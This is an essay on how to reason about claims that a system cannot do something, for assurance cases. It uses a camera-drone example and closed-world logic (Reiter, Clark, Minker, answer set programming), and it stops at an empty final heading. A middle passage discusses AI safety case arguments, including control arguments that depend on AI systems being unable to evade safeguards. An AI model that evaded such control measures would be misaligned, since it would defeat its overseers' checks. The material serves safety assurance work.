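# Closed-World and Open-World Reasoning About Capabilities in Assurance Cases

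## Assurance cases and what it means to say that a system cannot do something

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and self-driving cars, and researchers and AI developers have recently begun working out how to write them for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Usually the developer prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to put the system into service, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator then decides.

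Some assurance cases depend on an inability claim, the claim that a system could not perform a dangerous function even without safeguards. If the claim is true, nobody has to show that the safeguards work or that the system's owners are trustworthy. But often the only support for it is that nobody has listed the function among the system's capabilities or seen the system perform it. Inferring inability from this relies on what logicians call the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the records do not establish as false. Whether the inference is sound depends first on what "cannot" means.

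### The parts of an assurance case

For a long time, assurance meant following design rules for the product rather than arguing that it was safe. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), this changed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to complain that following rules did not make developers think through the safety of their own systems. Civil aviation still relies partly on a list. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explicitly explain why those 71 are enough, as Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. The list has served well on familiar aeroplanes, but Rushby worries that this record may not be relevant to new kinds of system.

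An assurance case adds the missing reasoning by arguing that the evidence is sufficient to support a top-level claim. The argument is a hierarchy of steps, each giving a reason to accept a higher claim based on lower claims or evidence, so that a vague claim ("the system is safe to operate") rests on claims and evidence specific enough to check. Buhl and colleagues add two requirements. The case must state its scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument convincingly shows otherwise, so leaving a dangerous function out of the case does not count in the system's favor.

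In a constructed example, a company sells a small drone for surveying farmland and building sites. The drone has a camera that sends pictures to the operator's tablet during flight, and a steering link, the radio connection over which it receives flight commands. People who live near the building sites worry about stalkers, so the company writes an assurance case claiming that the drone cannot follow a person. The evidence is an inventory of the drone's software, which contains no person-following function, and the logs of 200 test flights in which the drone never followed anyone. The argument is that a drone cannot follow a person if its software has no function for doing so and it never did so in tests.

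A side-claim, which is easy to leave out, states what must hold for a step of an argument to be valid. In the drone's case, it is roughly that the inventory covers every way the drone could come to follow somebody. In Rushby's example from aviation, an engineer argues that some element of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The argument works only if there are no other modes. Rushby compares this to the inequality x/y > 3, which makes sense only if y is not zero.

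A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or step in an argument. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, compares its role in an argument to that of a hazard in a system. For example, a defeater for test results might be that the testers ran a different version of the software from the one on sale. A reviewer would find a defeater for the drone company's argument in a few minutes, because a laptop could receive the camera's pictures, locate a person in them, and send commands over the steering link to keep that person in the middle. This software is not on the drone, so even an accurate inventory does not list it.

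The side-claim needed depends on the kind of step. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) relies mainly on decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into claims about parts, which requires a side-claim that the split leaves nothing out. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, as when a test suite stands in for real attacks, and the side-claim is that the stand-in is representative.

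Decomposition also requires a property that passes from the parts to the whole. Rushby remarks that nobody can show that an aeroplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Inability often does not pass from the parts to the whole either. The drone's camera cannot follow a person because it cannot move itself, the motors cannot because they have no way of detecting one, and the steering link only carries commands. These statements are all true, but together they do not show that the drone cannot follow a person, because it can do so when something connects the three parts.

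Engineers usually draw assurance cases as diagrams, in one of two notations. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London firm, and has nodes for claims, arguments and evidence, with side-claims attached to the argument nodes. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) comes from the University of York, where Tim Kelly developed much of it in his doctoral thesis in the 1990s. It uses the terms "goals" for claims, "strategies" for arguments and "solutions" for evidence, and has separate nodes for context, assumptions and justifications. Rushby finds the two similar in substance, with CAE putting more emphasis on why each step is justified and GSN more on the overall structure.

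One difference that has some bearing on inability claims is that GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its sub-goals, without a strategy in between, when the connection seems obvious. Rushby dislikes this because different readers may then supply different reasons for the connection. In the standard GSN example that he reproduces, a safety argument for a control system, the claim that all hazards have been identified appears as a single assumption node beside the main argument. Everything below it deals with three hazards, H1 to H3, and the diagram would look the same if there were a fourth.

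Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, that such evidence is hard to produce, and that some critics think the documents create false assurance. Practitioners mostly consider them effective. The main objection Rushby discusses is confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for reasons to think so. His remedy is to have several reviewers with different points of view look for defeaters. That seems right, and it works better when the claim is worded more exactly, because reviewers cannot look for counterexamples to a claim whose meaning shifts.

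### An exact definition of capability

A drone's maker and a worried neighbour could agree on all the facts and still give opposite answers about whether the drone can follow a person. The maker is thinking of the drone as it is sold, while the neighbour is thinking of the drone after a clever teenager has spent a weekend modifying it.

A usable definition has to bring this difference into the open. Let S be the system and f the function. Let C be a set of configurations, where a configuration is the hardware, software, settings, tools and connections that the system has at a given time. Let b be a budget, which may combine hours of work, money, computing power and level of skill. Then S can do f, relative to C and b, if some configuration in C and some procedure costing at most b make S do f. In symbols, with ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every":

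Can(S, f, C, b) ⇔ ∃c ∈ C, ∃p with cost(p) ≤ b: S does f in c under p.

Cannot(S, f, C, b) ⇔ ∀c ∈ C, ∀p with cost(p) ≤ b: S does not do f in c under p.

The function f needs to be defined as carefully as the other terms. Any camera drone can follow a person in the sense that a pilot can steer it after a jogger. The maker is presumably denying something narrower, for example that the drone can keep a chosen walking person in the picture for five minutes with nobody steering. In this example, f is that narrower function.

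If C contains only the drone with its factory software, in any of its settings and with nothing else connected, and b is an hour with the manual, the maker's claim is plausible. If C also contains the drone with a laptop on the other end of its steering link, and b is a weekend of a competent programmer's time, the claim is probably false, although the drone and the wording are the same. The sentence has no fixed truth value until someone states C and b, and an argument about whether it is true is mostly an argument about what to put in C.

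The definition also determines which results carry over. Enlarging C or raising b can turn a "cannot" into a "can" but never the reverse, because every configuration and procedure that was available before still is. If a maker shows inability for the drone with arbitrary laptops attached, the result therefore also holds for the drone alone. Showing inability for the drone alone does not establish anything about the drone with a laptop, though people usually want to reason in this direction because the narrower case is easier to test.

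The budget hides a further difficulty about what "can" means. Some philosophers analyse "can" as compatibility with the relevant facts. This works well for a sentence like "hydrangeas can grow here", which is true if the soil and climate allow it. Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility*, contrasts this with the case of Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know which sequence of turns would open it. She is physically able to make every turn in that sequence, but most people would still hesitate to say that she can open the safe.

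Suppose the safe takes three numbers, each from 0 to 99. That makes 1,000,000 combinations, and trying them all at ten seconds each takes about 116 days. If we count only the time needed to carry out a procedure, Maisy can open the safe in ten seconds. If we also count the time needed to find the procedure, an afternoon is almost certainly too short, but four months is enough. For assurance, it makes sense to count both, because real misusers have to find their methods too. But if somebody posts the combination online, the time needed falls from months to seconds. An inability claim that specifies a limit on time or other resources can therefore become false even though the system hasn't changed.

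### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

The two formulas need very different evidence, despite looking symmetrical. One successful flight is enough to show that the drone can follow a person. If it tracks one walker across one field for five minutes, in some configuration in C and within the budget, it has the capability, however many earlier flights failed. Showing that it cannot follow a person requires ruling out every combination of a configuration in C and a procedure within the budget, and a failed flight rules out only one.

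The list is long even for modest machines. Suppose the drone has 20 settings, each of which is either on or off. That gives 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, configurations, and flying each one for ten minutes would take about 20 years, even without breaks for charging. A tester who flies the drone as delivered and then changes one setting at a time, returning it to its original position before changing the next, would try only 21 configurations, about 0.002% of the total. The tester would miss any behaviour that appears only when two settings are on together, such as one that lets outside programs read the camera and another that lets them steer. Ten more settings would bring the number of configurations above a billion. These totals don't include the different procedures someone might try within each configuration, or any software someone might add.

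This leaves two ways to establish "cannot". One is an exhaustive check, which is feasible if C is small. Four settings give 16 configurations, and a team can test-fly all of them. Rushby lists decomposition by configuration among the standard steps of an assurance case. This step establishes the claim for each configuration and needs a side-claim that there are no others. The other way is to find a limit that all the configurations share, such as a battery too small to keep the drone in the air for an hour under any software. Such a limit covers every configuration at once, which no number of test flights could do. However, it tends to rule out less than the maker hoped, since the same battery is adequate for following a walker for five minutes.

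The statement that one success proves "can" needs a qualification. In lecture slides on the logic of ability, Nadathur describes Tara, a beginner at golf who misses most of her shots but once hits the ball from the tee into the hole. In the ordinary logic of possibility, Tara can make a hole in one, because whatever happens is possible. People are much less sure that she has the ability to make one, apparently because she could not do it reliably.

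The solution is to write the required reliability into the function. "Follows a walker for five minutes on at least eight flights out of ten" is a different function from "follows a walker for five minutes at least once", and a single lucky flight proves only the second. Which one belongs in an assurance case depends on the harm. If a misuser needs only one success and can try as often as he likes, even rare successes matter. A procedure that works one time in a hundred has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. The number of attempts therefore belongs in the budget, and dismissing a rare success as a fluke requires some reason to think that nobody will keep trying.

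### Lewis on which facts count

The word "can" means little until one fixes a background of facts. This is an old observation, and its best-known statement is in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976). Lewis imagines Tim, who travels back in time and, in 1921, lies in wait to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a fine rifle, plenty of practice and a clear line of fire, so it seems that he can kill Grandfather. But Grandfather died in his bed in 1957, so it seems that he cannot. Lewis argues that both statements are true. To say that something can happen is to say that it is compossible (jointly possible) with certain facts, and the context determines which facts those are.

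Lewis uses speaking Finnish as an everyday example. An ape cannot speak Finnish, given the facts about its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can, given the corresponding facts about his own, but he cannot if we also include the fact that he has never learnt the language. The same person may be able to do something relative to one set of facts and unable to do it relative to a larger set.

The drone fits this pattern. Its following a walker is compatible with the facts about its camera, motors and steering link, but not with those facts plus the fact that only the factory software ever controls it. Holding more facts fixed amounts to shrinking C. Lewis allows either choice of facts, but adds, "But choose." The mistake is to switch between the two, and inability claims are very prone to it. An engineer tests the drone with the factory software held fixed, and someone who reads in the summary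 that the drone cannot follow a person takes this as a statement about the aircraft itself.

Lewis also describes how fatalists argue that people can do less than they think. They take a fact that people would ordinarily consider irrelevant to what someone can do, typically one about the future, and present it as relevant. A drone maker argues the same way if it reasons that its drone cannot follow people because no customer will ever connect a tracking program to it. Even if that forecast about customers is correct, it does not reduce what the drone can do.

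Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, gives counterexamples to Lewis's account, which he takes to be the thesis that, relative to certain facts, someone can do a thing if and only if doing it is logically compatible with those facts. Speaking Finnish without having learnt it would be a miracle but not a contradiction, so the thesis implies that, relative to the fact that someone never learnt Finnish, they can speak it. Speaking Finnish is also compatible with unrelated facts, such as who is President of the United States, but it would be absurd to conclude that everyone can speak Finnish relative to the President's identity. Garrett thinks one can either keep the idea that "can" is relative to background facts and explain the relation better, or give up the relativity.

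The definition with C and b takes the first approach. It requires a configuration and a procedure that actually bring f about, whereas the thesis that Garrett attacks requires only the absence of a contradiction, so irrelevant facts do not affect the result. It also gives a sensible result for Finnish. An English speaker with a budget of one afternoon cannot hold a conversation in it, but with a budget of several years of lessons very likely can.

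Garrett quotes a different complaint, from the philosopher James Van Cleve, about the relativity itself. A man menaced by a crocodile wants to know whether he can escape, and it doesn't help him to learn that he can relative to some facts and cannot relative to others. A regulator might say the same about the drone. But the relevant facts for the man are those of his actual situation, and the regulator's decision likewise determines which facts to hold fixed. If the question is whether to allow the drone on general sale, C has to contain whatever buyers can turn it into. If the question is whether one survey firm may fly it under supervision, a much smaller C will do. The maker is free to choose a C, but one that does not match the decision is no use to the person deciding.

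Lewis later moved to another account, in notes published after his death. As Garrett reports it, a person is able to do something if there are no obstacles to it, where an obstacle is something that would prevent the action and would still exist if things were slightly different. Garrett has objections to this account too (it does not explain why nobody can sit and stand at the same time), but it is a useful rough test for engineered systems. The missing tracking program prevents the drone from following anyone only until somebody writes or downloads one, which is a small difference. If the drone had no camera or other sensor that could detect people, it would need a much bigger change. An inability claim that rests on the first sort of obstacle deserves much less confidence than one that rests on the second.

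### "Cannot" and four statements that resemble it

Several other statements can pass for "cannot" in a sales brochure or a meeting. They differ in what would make them false.

| Statement | In the drone's case | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot | No configuration in C and no procedure within b makes the drone follow a walker | One successful flight within C and b |
| It is prevented from doing so | The steering link accepts commands only from the maker's own app | A way round the lock |
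| It would not choose to | No counterpart in a simple drone; an AI model piloting it might decline the request | One occasion on which the model complies |
| It is not meant to | The design documents give surveying as the drone's purpose | A change in the maker's intentions, and nothing that the drone does |
| It does not | No flight log shows the drone following anyone | One such log |

The fact that a system has not done something does not establish that it cannot. In Garrett's example, a garden gate stands open all day while Tim strolls past it. Nobody closes it, but Tim may still have been able to. Likewise, the 200 test flights in which the drone followed nobody do not show that it cannot follow someone, especially if nobody on those flights was trying to make it do so.

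Saying that a drone "is not meant to" follow walkers describes its purpose, even if it can follow them all day. Engineering practice encourages people to confuse purpose with capability. Rushby points out that safety and security requirements often state what must not happen, whereas development is organised around what should happen. People ask for a banking system that is secure, rather than a secure system that does banking. Components also have properties that nobody required. Rushby thinks violations arise more often from unanticipated attributes or behaviour of a component, or of another system with which it interacts, than from conflicts among the stated requirements. For example, a steering link that fully meets its requirement by obeying any well-formed command can also serve as half of a tracking system.

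The remaining three statements correspond to three recognised kinds of argument in AI safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets them out, and Goemans and colleagues give each a one-line form. An inability argument is that the system is not capable of X "even absent any safeguards". A control argument is that the system is not capable of X given the existing safeguards. A trustworthiness argument is that the system may be capable of X but will avoid it because it will consistently behave well. Clymer and colleagues include a fourth kind, deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for the safety of other AI systems. They expected developers to move through the four in that order as systems grow more powerful, starting with inability because it suits weak systems best.

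In the notation above, inability and control arguments differ in C. For an inability argument, C includes configurations with the safeguards switched off. Clymer and colleagues make it broader still, requiring that the system be incapable of causing a catastrophe in any setting it could realistically be in, for example on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power, and even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at the task. For a control argument, C contains only configurations in which the safeguards are running. This smaller set makes the claim easier to defend, but the developer must also show that nobody can move the system out of the set. In the standard structure that Clymer and colleagues give, a control argument includes the premise that users and AI systems are incapable of evading the control measures, and the support for that premise has the same form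 as an inability argument. So a developer who switches from an inability argument to a control argument still has to defend a "cannot" claim, now about evading the safeguards, for some set of configurations and some budget.

Trustworthiness arguments concern what a system will not do, and they fail in different ways from arguments about what it cannot do. The evidence is that the system behaved well wherever evaluators could judge it reliably, and the premise that needs defending is that it will continue to behave well in use. Clymer and colleagues name two threats to that premise. The conditions of use may differ from those of testing, and the tests may have missed rare inputs that cause catastrophic misbehaviour.

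Some of this literature does state C and b, at least in outline. The illustrative safety case in Buhl and colleagues describes a model that anyone with a free online account can use. It allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and added software, and for further training with more than 10% of the computing power used in the original training. Once developments have used up those allowances, the developer has to prepare a new case. A reader therefore knows what the claim covers and when it lapses, even if the figures are debatable. The right C also depends on how the model is released. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an open-source system after release, because anyone can copy it and pass it on, and they conclude that a safety case for such a system may need more foresight. For an inability claim, this means that C has to allow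 for later changes that strangers will make and the developer will never see.

Evidence for one kind of argument is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If a tester asks an AI model to help with a cyberattack and the model refuses, the refusal is some evidence that the model is trustworthy or that a safeguard is working. It is hardly evidence of inability, since a model that could carry out the attack might refuse in the same words as one that could not. The same mistake is possible with the drone. If a tester connects a laptop to the steering link and the link rejects the laptop's commands, the test log will record that the drone failed to follow anyone, but the tester has learnt only about the lock on the link.

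## Closed-world and open-world reasoning

The drone company's inventory listed no person-following function, so the company concluded that the drone could not follow a person. The exact rule behind this kind of inference comes from database research in the 1970s. Programmers wanted a computer to answer "no" whenever nothing in its records made the answer "yes", and ordinary logic does not allow this.

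### Reiter's rule

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the rule its standard form. (The paper came out as a book chapter in 1978, the date people usually attach to it.) Let T be a theory, meaning the facts and general rules that somebody has recorded. A ground atom is a simple statement about named things, with no "not", "and" or "or" in it, such as "Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". Write T ⊢ A for "T proves A", T ⊬ A for "T does not prove A", and ¬A for "not A". The closed-world assumption replaces T with a larger theory:

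CWA(T) = T ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom and T ⊬ A}.

The closed-world assumption adds to a theory T the negation of every ground atom that T does not prove. Answers to questions then follow from the enlarged theory by ordinary logic. For example, someone who finds no database entry connecting flight 103 with Toulouse concludes that the flight doesn't go there.

Reiter also gives an example with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. A table contains four facts: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If asked who does not teach B, people would answer c and d. Ordinary logic gives no names, because the table records only who teaches whom and does not rule out that c also teaches B. To get the expected answer from ordinary logic, somebody would have to record the negative facts as well. There are eight of those in this small example, and an airline would have to list every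 pair of cities that each of its flights does not connect. The closed-world assumption makes it unnecessary to record the negative facts.

Reiter points out that closed-world reasoning requires a record with no gaps. If the person who drew up the table didn't know whether a teaches C, leaving that pair out would be an error, because the rule would then imply that a does not teach C.

The drone's records fit into the same form. Let C contain only the drone as it is today, with whatever is connected to it, and keep the function and the budget fixed. Write "follow" for the statement that the drone can follow a walker, in the sense defined earlier. The records are:

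camera ∧ tracker ∧ link → follow

camera

link

The first line is the general rule that a camera, tracking software and a steering link together allow following (∧ means "and", → means "if … then"). The other two lines record that the drone has a camera and a steering link. T has no entry about tracking software, so it proves neither "tracker" nor "follow". The closed-world assumption therefore adds ¬tracker and ¬follow, and the company gets the answer "cannot".

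### Negation as failure and Clark's completion

Reiter's rule defines which negations to add, but a computer cannot write them all down. It can instead use negation as failure, a rule for inferring not-P if every possible proof of P fails (Clark, 1978, *Negation as Failure*). The programming language Prolog used such a rule from 1975, before anyone had satisfactorily explained why its conclusions should be true.

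To check whether "not follow" holds for the drone, the computer tries to prove "follow". Only one rule ends in "follow", and it requires a camera, a tracker and a link. The camera is on record, but there is no fact or rule for the tracker, so the proof fails and the computer concludes "not follow".

Clark's account of why this is legitimate is that people who write down rules mean more than they write. They write "if" and mean "if and only if". The database with these stronger readings filled in is called its completion, and Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negations that follow from the completion by ordinary logic. artint.info's *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, part of an online AI textbook, gives the general recipe. If the rules for a statement a are "a if b₁", "a if b₂" and so on up to "a if bₙ", the completion is

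a ↔ b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ … ∨ bₙ,

where ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "if and only if". A statement with no rules and no entry gets a ↔ false. The drone's completion is then:

follow ↔ camera ∧ tracker ∧ link

tracker ↔ false

camera ↔ true

link ↔ true

Ordinary logic proves ¬follow from these four lines, so the conclusion is a valid deduction from extra premises, not a guess from missing information. This is the most useful feature of the completion for an assurance case, because a reviewer can ask what evidence the company has for the first two lines. The company has evidence for only half of the first line, that the three things together are enough. If the inventory covers only the drone's own software, the company has evidence for only part of the second.

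Reiter's rule and the completion agree about the drone, but they can disagree when rules are circular. Suppose the records contain only that the drone accepts outside commands if it is in guest mode, and that it is in guest mode if it accepts outside commands. T proves neither statement, so Reiter's rule makes both false. The completion requires only that both be true or both be false. A Prolog-style search would loop forever without failing, so it supports no conclusion. According to the textbook, when there are no circular rules, the completion is always consistent and settles every statement as true or false.

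All of these methods are non-monotonic. A logic is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. Ordinary logic is monotonic because a proof from the old premises is still a proof when new ones are added. Lifschitz's *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model* gives a small program in which a and b both have property p, only a is known to have q, and anything with p and without q has r. The program yields the conclusion that b has r, but adding the fact that b has q removes that conclusion.

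The same happens to the drone. If someone adds "tracker" to the records, T proves "follow", and the earlier "cannot" no longer holds. The step from T to ¬follow depended on the whole of T not proving "follow", and a single new entry anywhere in T can change that. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, observes that "fail to deduce" is not a notion of ordinary logic, because it concerns what one can prove and not the things the statements describe.

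People need non-monotonic reasoning to get through an ordinary day, so using it is not a fault in itself. But a board that reads "the drone cannot follow a person" in an assurance case may well assume that later information cannot overturn that conclusion.

### The open world and its third answer

Under the open-world assumption, T means only what is in it. A question about a statement A then has three possible answers, provided T doesn't contradict itself:

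- proved, if T ⊢ A;
- refuted, if T ⊢ ¬A;
- unknown, if T proves neither.

For the original drone records the answer is "unknown", because every line of the records is true in two situations with different answers. In the first, the drone has a camera and a link but no tracking software, so it cannot follow anyone. In the second, a laptop connected to the drone is running tracking software, so the drone can follow someone. No valid argument from the records alone can show which situation is the real one.

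"Unknown" describes the records. The drone itself either can or cannot follow a walker, given C and the budget, whatever the records contain. "Unknown" also does not mean that the chances are even. An engineer who has seen many survey drones might think, perhaps correctly, that this one is very unlikely to have a tracker connected, but that probability judgement needs its own evidence.

Adding the entry "tracker" changes the open-world answer from "unknown" to "proved" and the closed-world answer from "cannot" to "can". Only the person who said "cannot" has to retract a claim about the drone.

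How serious this is depends on why the entry is new. If an inspector discovers a tracking program that had been on the connected laptop all along, the "cannot" was false when the company issued it. If a customer installed the program yesterday, the "cannot" may have been true then but no longer is. Reiter's rule treats the two cases alike, since both add a new line to T. An assurance case should distinguish them, because a missed program means the search needs to be better, while a newly installed one means the search has to be repeated whenever the system changes.

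### Missing parts and missing routes

So far there has been only one way for the drone to follow somebody. Suppose a stalker slips a small radio beacon into a walker's bag. The beacon transmits its position, the drone gets its own position from satellites, and its ordinary autopilot flies to the coordinates that arrive from the beacon and keeps the camera pointed at them. No software has to find a person in the pictures. This gives a second rule:

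camera ∧ beacon ∧ satnav → follow

Suppose an inspector searches the drone and everything connected to it, and proves that there is no tracking software. The company can then add ¬tracker to its records as a fact, without relying on a closed-world assumption. Under the open world, whether the drone can follow a walker is still "unknown", because the first rule makes three things sufficient for following without making them necessary. Concluding from the missing tracker that the drone cannot follow is the same mistake as concluding that the street is dry because it hasn't rained, when a water main may have burst.

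Two separate completeness claims are hiding in the company's "cannot". Completeness of parts means that the list of what is on or connected to the drone leaves out nothing relevant, so that an unlisted tracker is an absent tracker. Completeness of routes means that the list of ways to perform the function leaves none out. With the two rules above, the claim about routes is:

follow → (camera ∧ tracker ∧ link) ∨ (camera ∧ beacon ∧ satnav)

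If this is true and there is neither a tracker nor a beacon, both routes are blocked, and ordinary logic is enough to prove ¬follow. The proof requires both completeness claims.

| What the records contain | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| First rule, camera, link | Cannot | Unknown |
| The same, plus a tracker | Can | Can |
| The same as the first row, plus proof that there is no tracker | Cannot | Unknown |
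| First rule, camera, link, plus proof that there are no routes other than the first | Cannot | Unknown |
| Both rules, camera, link, plus proof that there are no other routes, no tracker and no beacon | Cannot | Cannot |

The closed-world column gives "cannot" in four of the five rows, though the company's knowledge in those four differs a great deal.

Clark's completion contains both claims, but they are easy to miss because the same procedure produces them. According to artint.info, the assumption is that the rules for each statement cover all the cases in which it is true, and "in particular, an atom with no clauses is false" (a clause is a fact or rule). The procedure yields a claim about routes when applied to "follow" and a claim about parts when applied to "tracker".

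The two claims rest on different kinds of evidence. A patient inspector can finish searching a drone, its memory and its connections, but there is no comparable object to search for routes. The claim that the list of routes is complete is about what physics allows and what other people might think of, so someone can falsify it by thinking of the beacon, without touching the drone.

A shared limit, such as the battery mentioned earlier, can spare an engineer the work of listing routes. In the notation, such a limit is a rule that runs in the opposite direction, from following to what it requires:

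follow → five minutes of power

If the battery cannot supply five minutes of power, ordinary logic gives ¬follow, even under the open-world assumption. This conclusion still covers all routes, including those nobody has invented, but a measurement of the battery and some knowledge of motors can support it.

### When the record contains an "or"

Sometimes a record establishes that one of two things is true without establishing which. Suppose the company's workshop installed one of two optional packages on the drone, the tracker or a mapping program, and the invoice shows only that the customer paid for one of them. The record then contains

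tracker ∨ mapping.

The record proves neither "tracker" nor "mapping". Reiter's rule therefore adds both ¬tracker and ¬mapping, which together contradict the record. Ordinary logic can prove any statement from a contradiction, including both that the drone can follow a walker and that it cannot.

Reiter demonstrates the problem with this kind of example and shows that a large class of databases avoids it. A Horn database contains only facts, rules of the form "if these things hold, then that one holds", and statements that certain things cannot all hold together. It has no entry that offers a choice between two positive statements. A consistent Horn database stays consistent under the closed-world assumption. The drone's original records fit this form, but the invoice does not.

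In practice, the contradiction can go unnoticed. One reviewer finds no record of the tracker and writes "absent". A week later, another reviewer finds no record of the mapping program and also writes "absent". Each answer looks reasonable alone, and only someone who compares both with the invoice will see that they cannot both be right.

Jack Minker, who co-edited the volume containing Reiter's and Clark's chapters, published a repair in 1982, the generalized closed-world assumption, which uses minimal models. A model of T assigns true or false to each atom so that everything in T holds. It is minimal if changing one or more of its true atoms to false never produces another model. Minker's rule adds ¬A only if A is false in every minimal model.

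The first drone rule, the camera, the link and the invoice together have two minimal models. In one, the true atoms are camera, link, tracker and follow. In the other, they are camera, link and mapping. "Tracker", "mapping" and "follow" are each true in one of the two models, so this closed-world rule adds none of their negations. Whether the drone can follow stays open, as it should when the company doesn't know which package it installed.

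An equivalent version of the rule, stated without models, withholds ¬A whenever T proves "A or K" but not K itself, for some further atom or list of alternatives K. Here T proves "tracker or mapping" but not "mapping", so the rule withholds ¬tracker.

Minker's repair removes the contradiction but not the more basic problem. Since "beacon" is false in both minimal models, his rule still adds ¬beacon, though nobody has looked for a beacon. The rule leaves a possibility open only if someone has recorded it as one side of an "or". It assumes that any unmentioned possibility is false, as Reiter's original rule does.

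### Two kinds of "not"

Traditional logic programs cannot distinguish "we found no tracker on record" from "we established that there is no tracker". In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) regard this inability to deal directly with incomplete information as an important limitation, and they add a second negation to remove it. Their extension is now part of answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem with rules and a solver computes the sets of statements, called answer sets, that fit those rules.

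The first negation, written "not p", is default negation, also called negation as failure. It holds if p is not in the answer set. Lifschitz describes it as expressing the absence of belief. The second, written "-p", is strong or classical negation, and it holds if -p is in the answer set. Lecture slides from TU Dresden describe the contrast in the same terms.

A rule for releasing the drone shows how much can depend on the choice (":-" means "if"):

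`release :- not tracker.`

`release :- -tracker.`

If nobody has looked for tracking software, the first rule permits release and the second does not. In a meeting, people would probably express both rules as "release it if there is no tracker".

With both negations available, an author can state the closed-world assumption as an ordinary line of the program, for one predicate at a time. The line is

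`-p :- not p.`

which means that p is false if there is no reason to believe p. The drone's program with this line for the tracker is:

`follow :- camera, tracker, link.`

`camera.`

`link.`

`-tracker :- not tracker.`

Its one answer set contains camera, link and -tracker. It contains neither "follow" nor "-follow", so the question whether the drone can follow is open, as it should be when only the list of parts is closed. To get "-follow", the company has to add another line, and there are two candidates:

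`-follow :- not follow.`

`-follow :- -tracker.`

The first line is the closed-world assumption for "follow". The second is a claim about routes, that following requires a tracker. Either line lets the company conclude "cannot". Suppose someone then adds the second route, together with a beacon and satellite positioning. With the first line, the program now yields "follow" and drops "-follow" without an error. With the second, it yields both "follow" and "-follow", so the solver finds no consistent answer set. This failure is inconvenient, but it forces somebody to notice that the claim about routes was false.

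Reiter similarly observes that a database can answer questions using only positive facts and a default for the negative ones, but needs negative knowledge to catch bad updates. In his example, a new entry that one block supports another conflicts with the rest of the scene only because of the rule that two blocks cannot support each other. If a company has recorded "-tracker" as the result of an inspection and someone later enters "tracker", the two entries conflict and the company can check which is wrong. If the absence of a tracker was only a default, the new entry replaces it and nobody has a reason to check.

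None of these lines is evidence, since a false "-p :- not p" looks the same as a true one. But they make the assumption explicit, so a reviewer can point to it and ask for support.

### Declaring part of a record complete

A strict open-world reading is often too cautious. *Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* gives an example in which people know that a telephone number does not belong to Bart Delvaux, but an open-world reading of the table leaves the question undecided. Most real records are complete about some things but not others.

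*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a program that keeps track of where its information is complete. The program is a "softbot", a software robot that carries out tasks on a Unix computer, and it could not assume that it had information about every file. But some commands return exhaustive information, such as `ls -a`, which lists all the files in a directory. After running it on the directory /tex, the softbot can conclude that any file not listed is not there. Golden, Etzioni and Weld do not consider this a closed-world assumption, because the softbot got complete information about that directory by running the command.

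The softbot stores this in a second database of local closed-world statements, written LCW(Φ). Such a statement means that every true instance of Φ is already in the main database of facts. To answer a question, the softbot first looks in the main database and returns the answer if it is there. If not, it checks whether the second database establishes that the main one is complete for that kind of fact. The answer is "false" if it does and "unknown" otherwise.

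Completeness statements were originally meant to prevent pointless searching. A softbot looking for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for under $80 might ask the airline and find none. If it has no record that the airline's answer is exhaustive, it has to ask travel agents too, perhaps the same one several times. With a completeness statement for the airline's answer, it can stop there. Such statements are also useful to safety reviewers, because an open-world review without them would never end.

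Complete knowledge can also become incomplete. In the softbot's world, compressing a file in a directory makes the file's length unknown, so the softbot no longer knows all the lengths there. Moving in a file of unknown length has the same effect. Moving a file out keeps the knowledge complete, because the lengths of the remaining files are still known. Golden and colleagues assume for most purposes that nothing changes without the softbot's knowledge, but the softbot does not fully rely on this assumption. It attaches expiration times to its beliefs, including its beliefs about completeness.

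A technician might copy the full contents of the drone's memory and identify every program in it. The company could then declare its record of software installed on the drone complete until the next installation. It could answer "no" when asked whether there is a tracker on the drone, but it would have to answer "unknown" for a laptop at the other end of the steering link, because the memory listing doesn't cover laptops. Whether the drone can follow a walker is therefore also unknown, since a tracker in either place would be enough.

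Etzioni, Golden and Weld published the approach in a journal three years later, as *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (1997). Other researchers have formalized local closure in different ways. In *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas offer an inference method that covers the earlier one as a special case. They consider the open world necessary in most realistic robotics applications, and local statements of completeness make it workable.

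### When closure is justified

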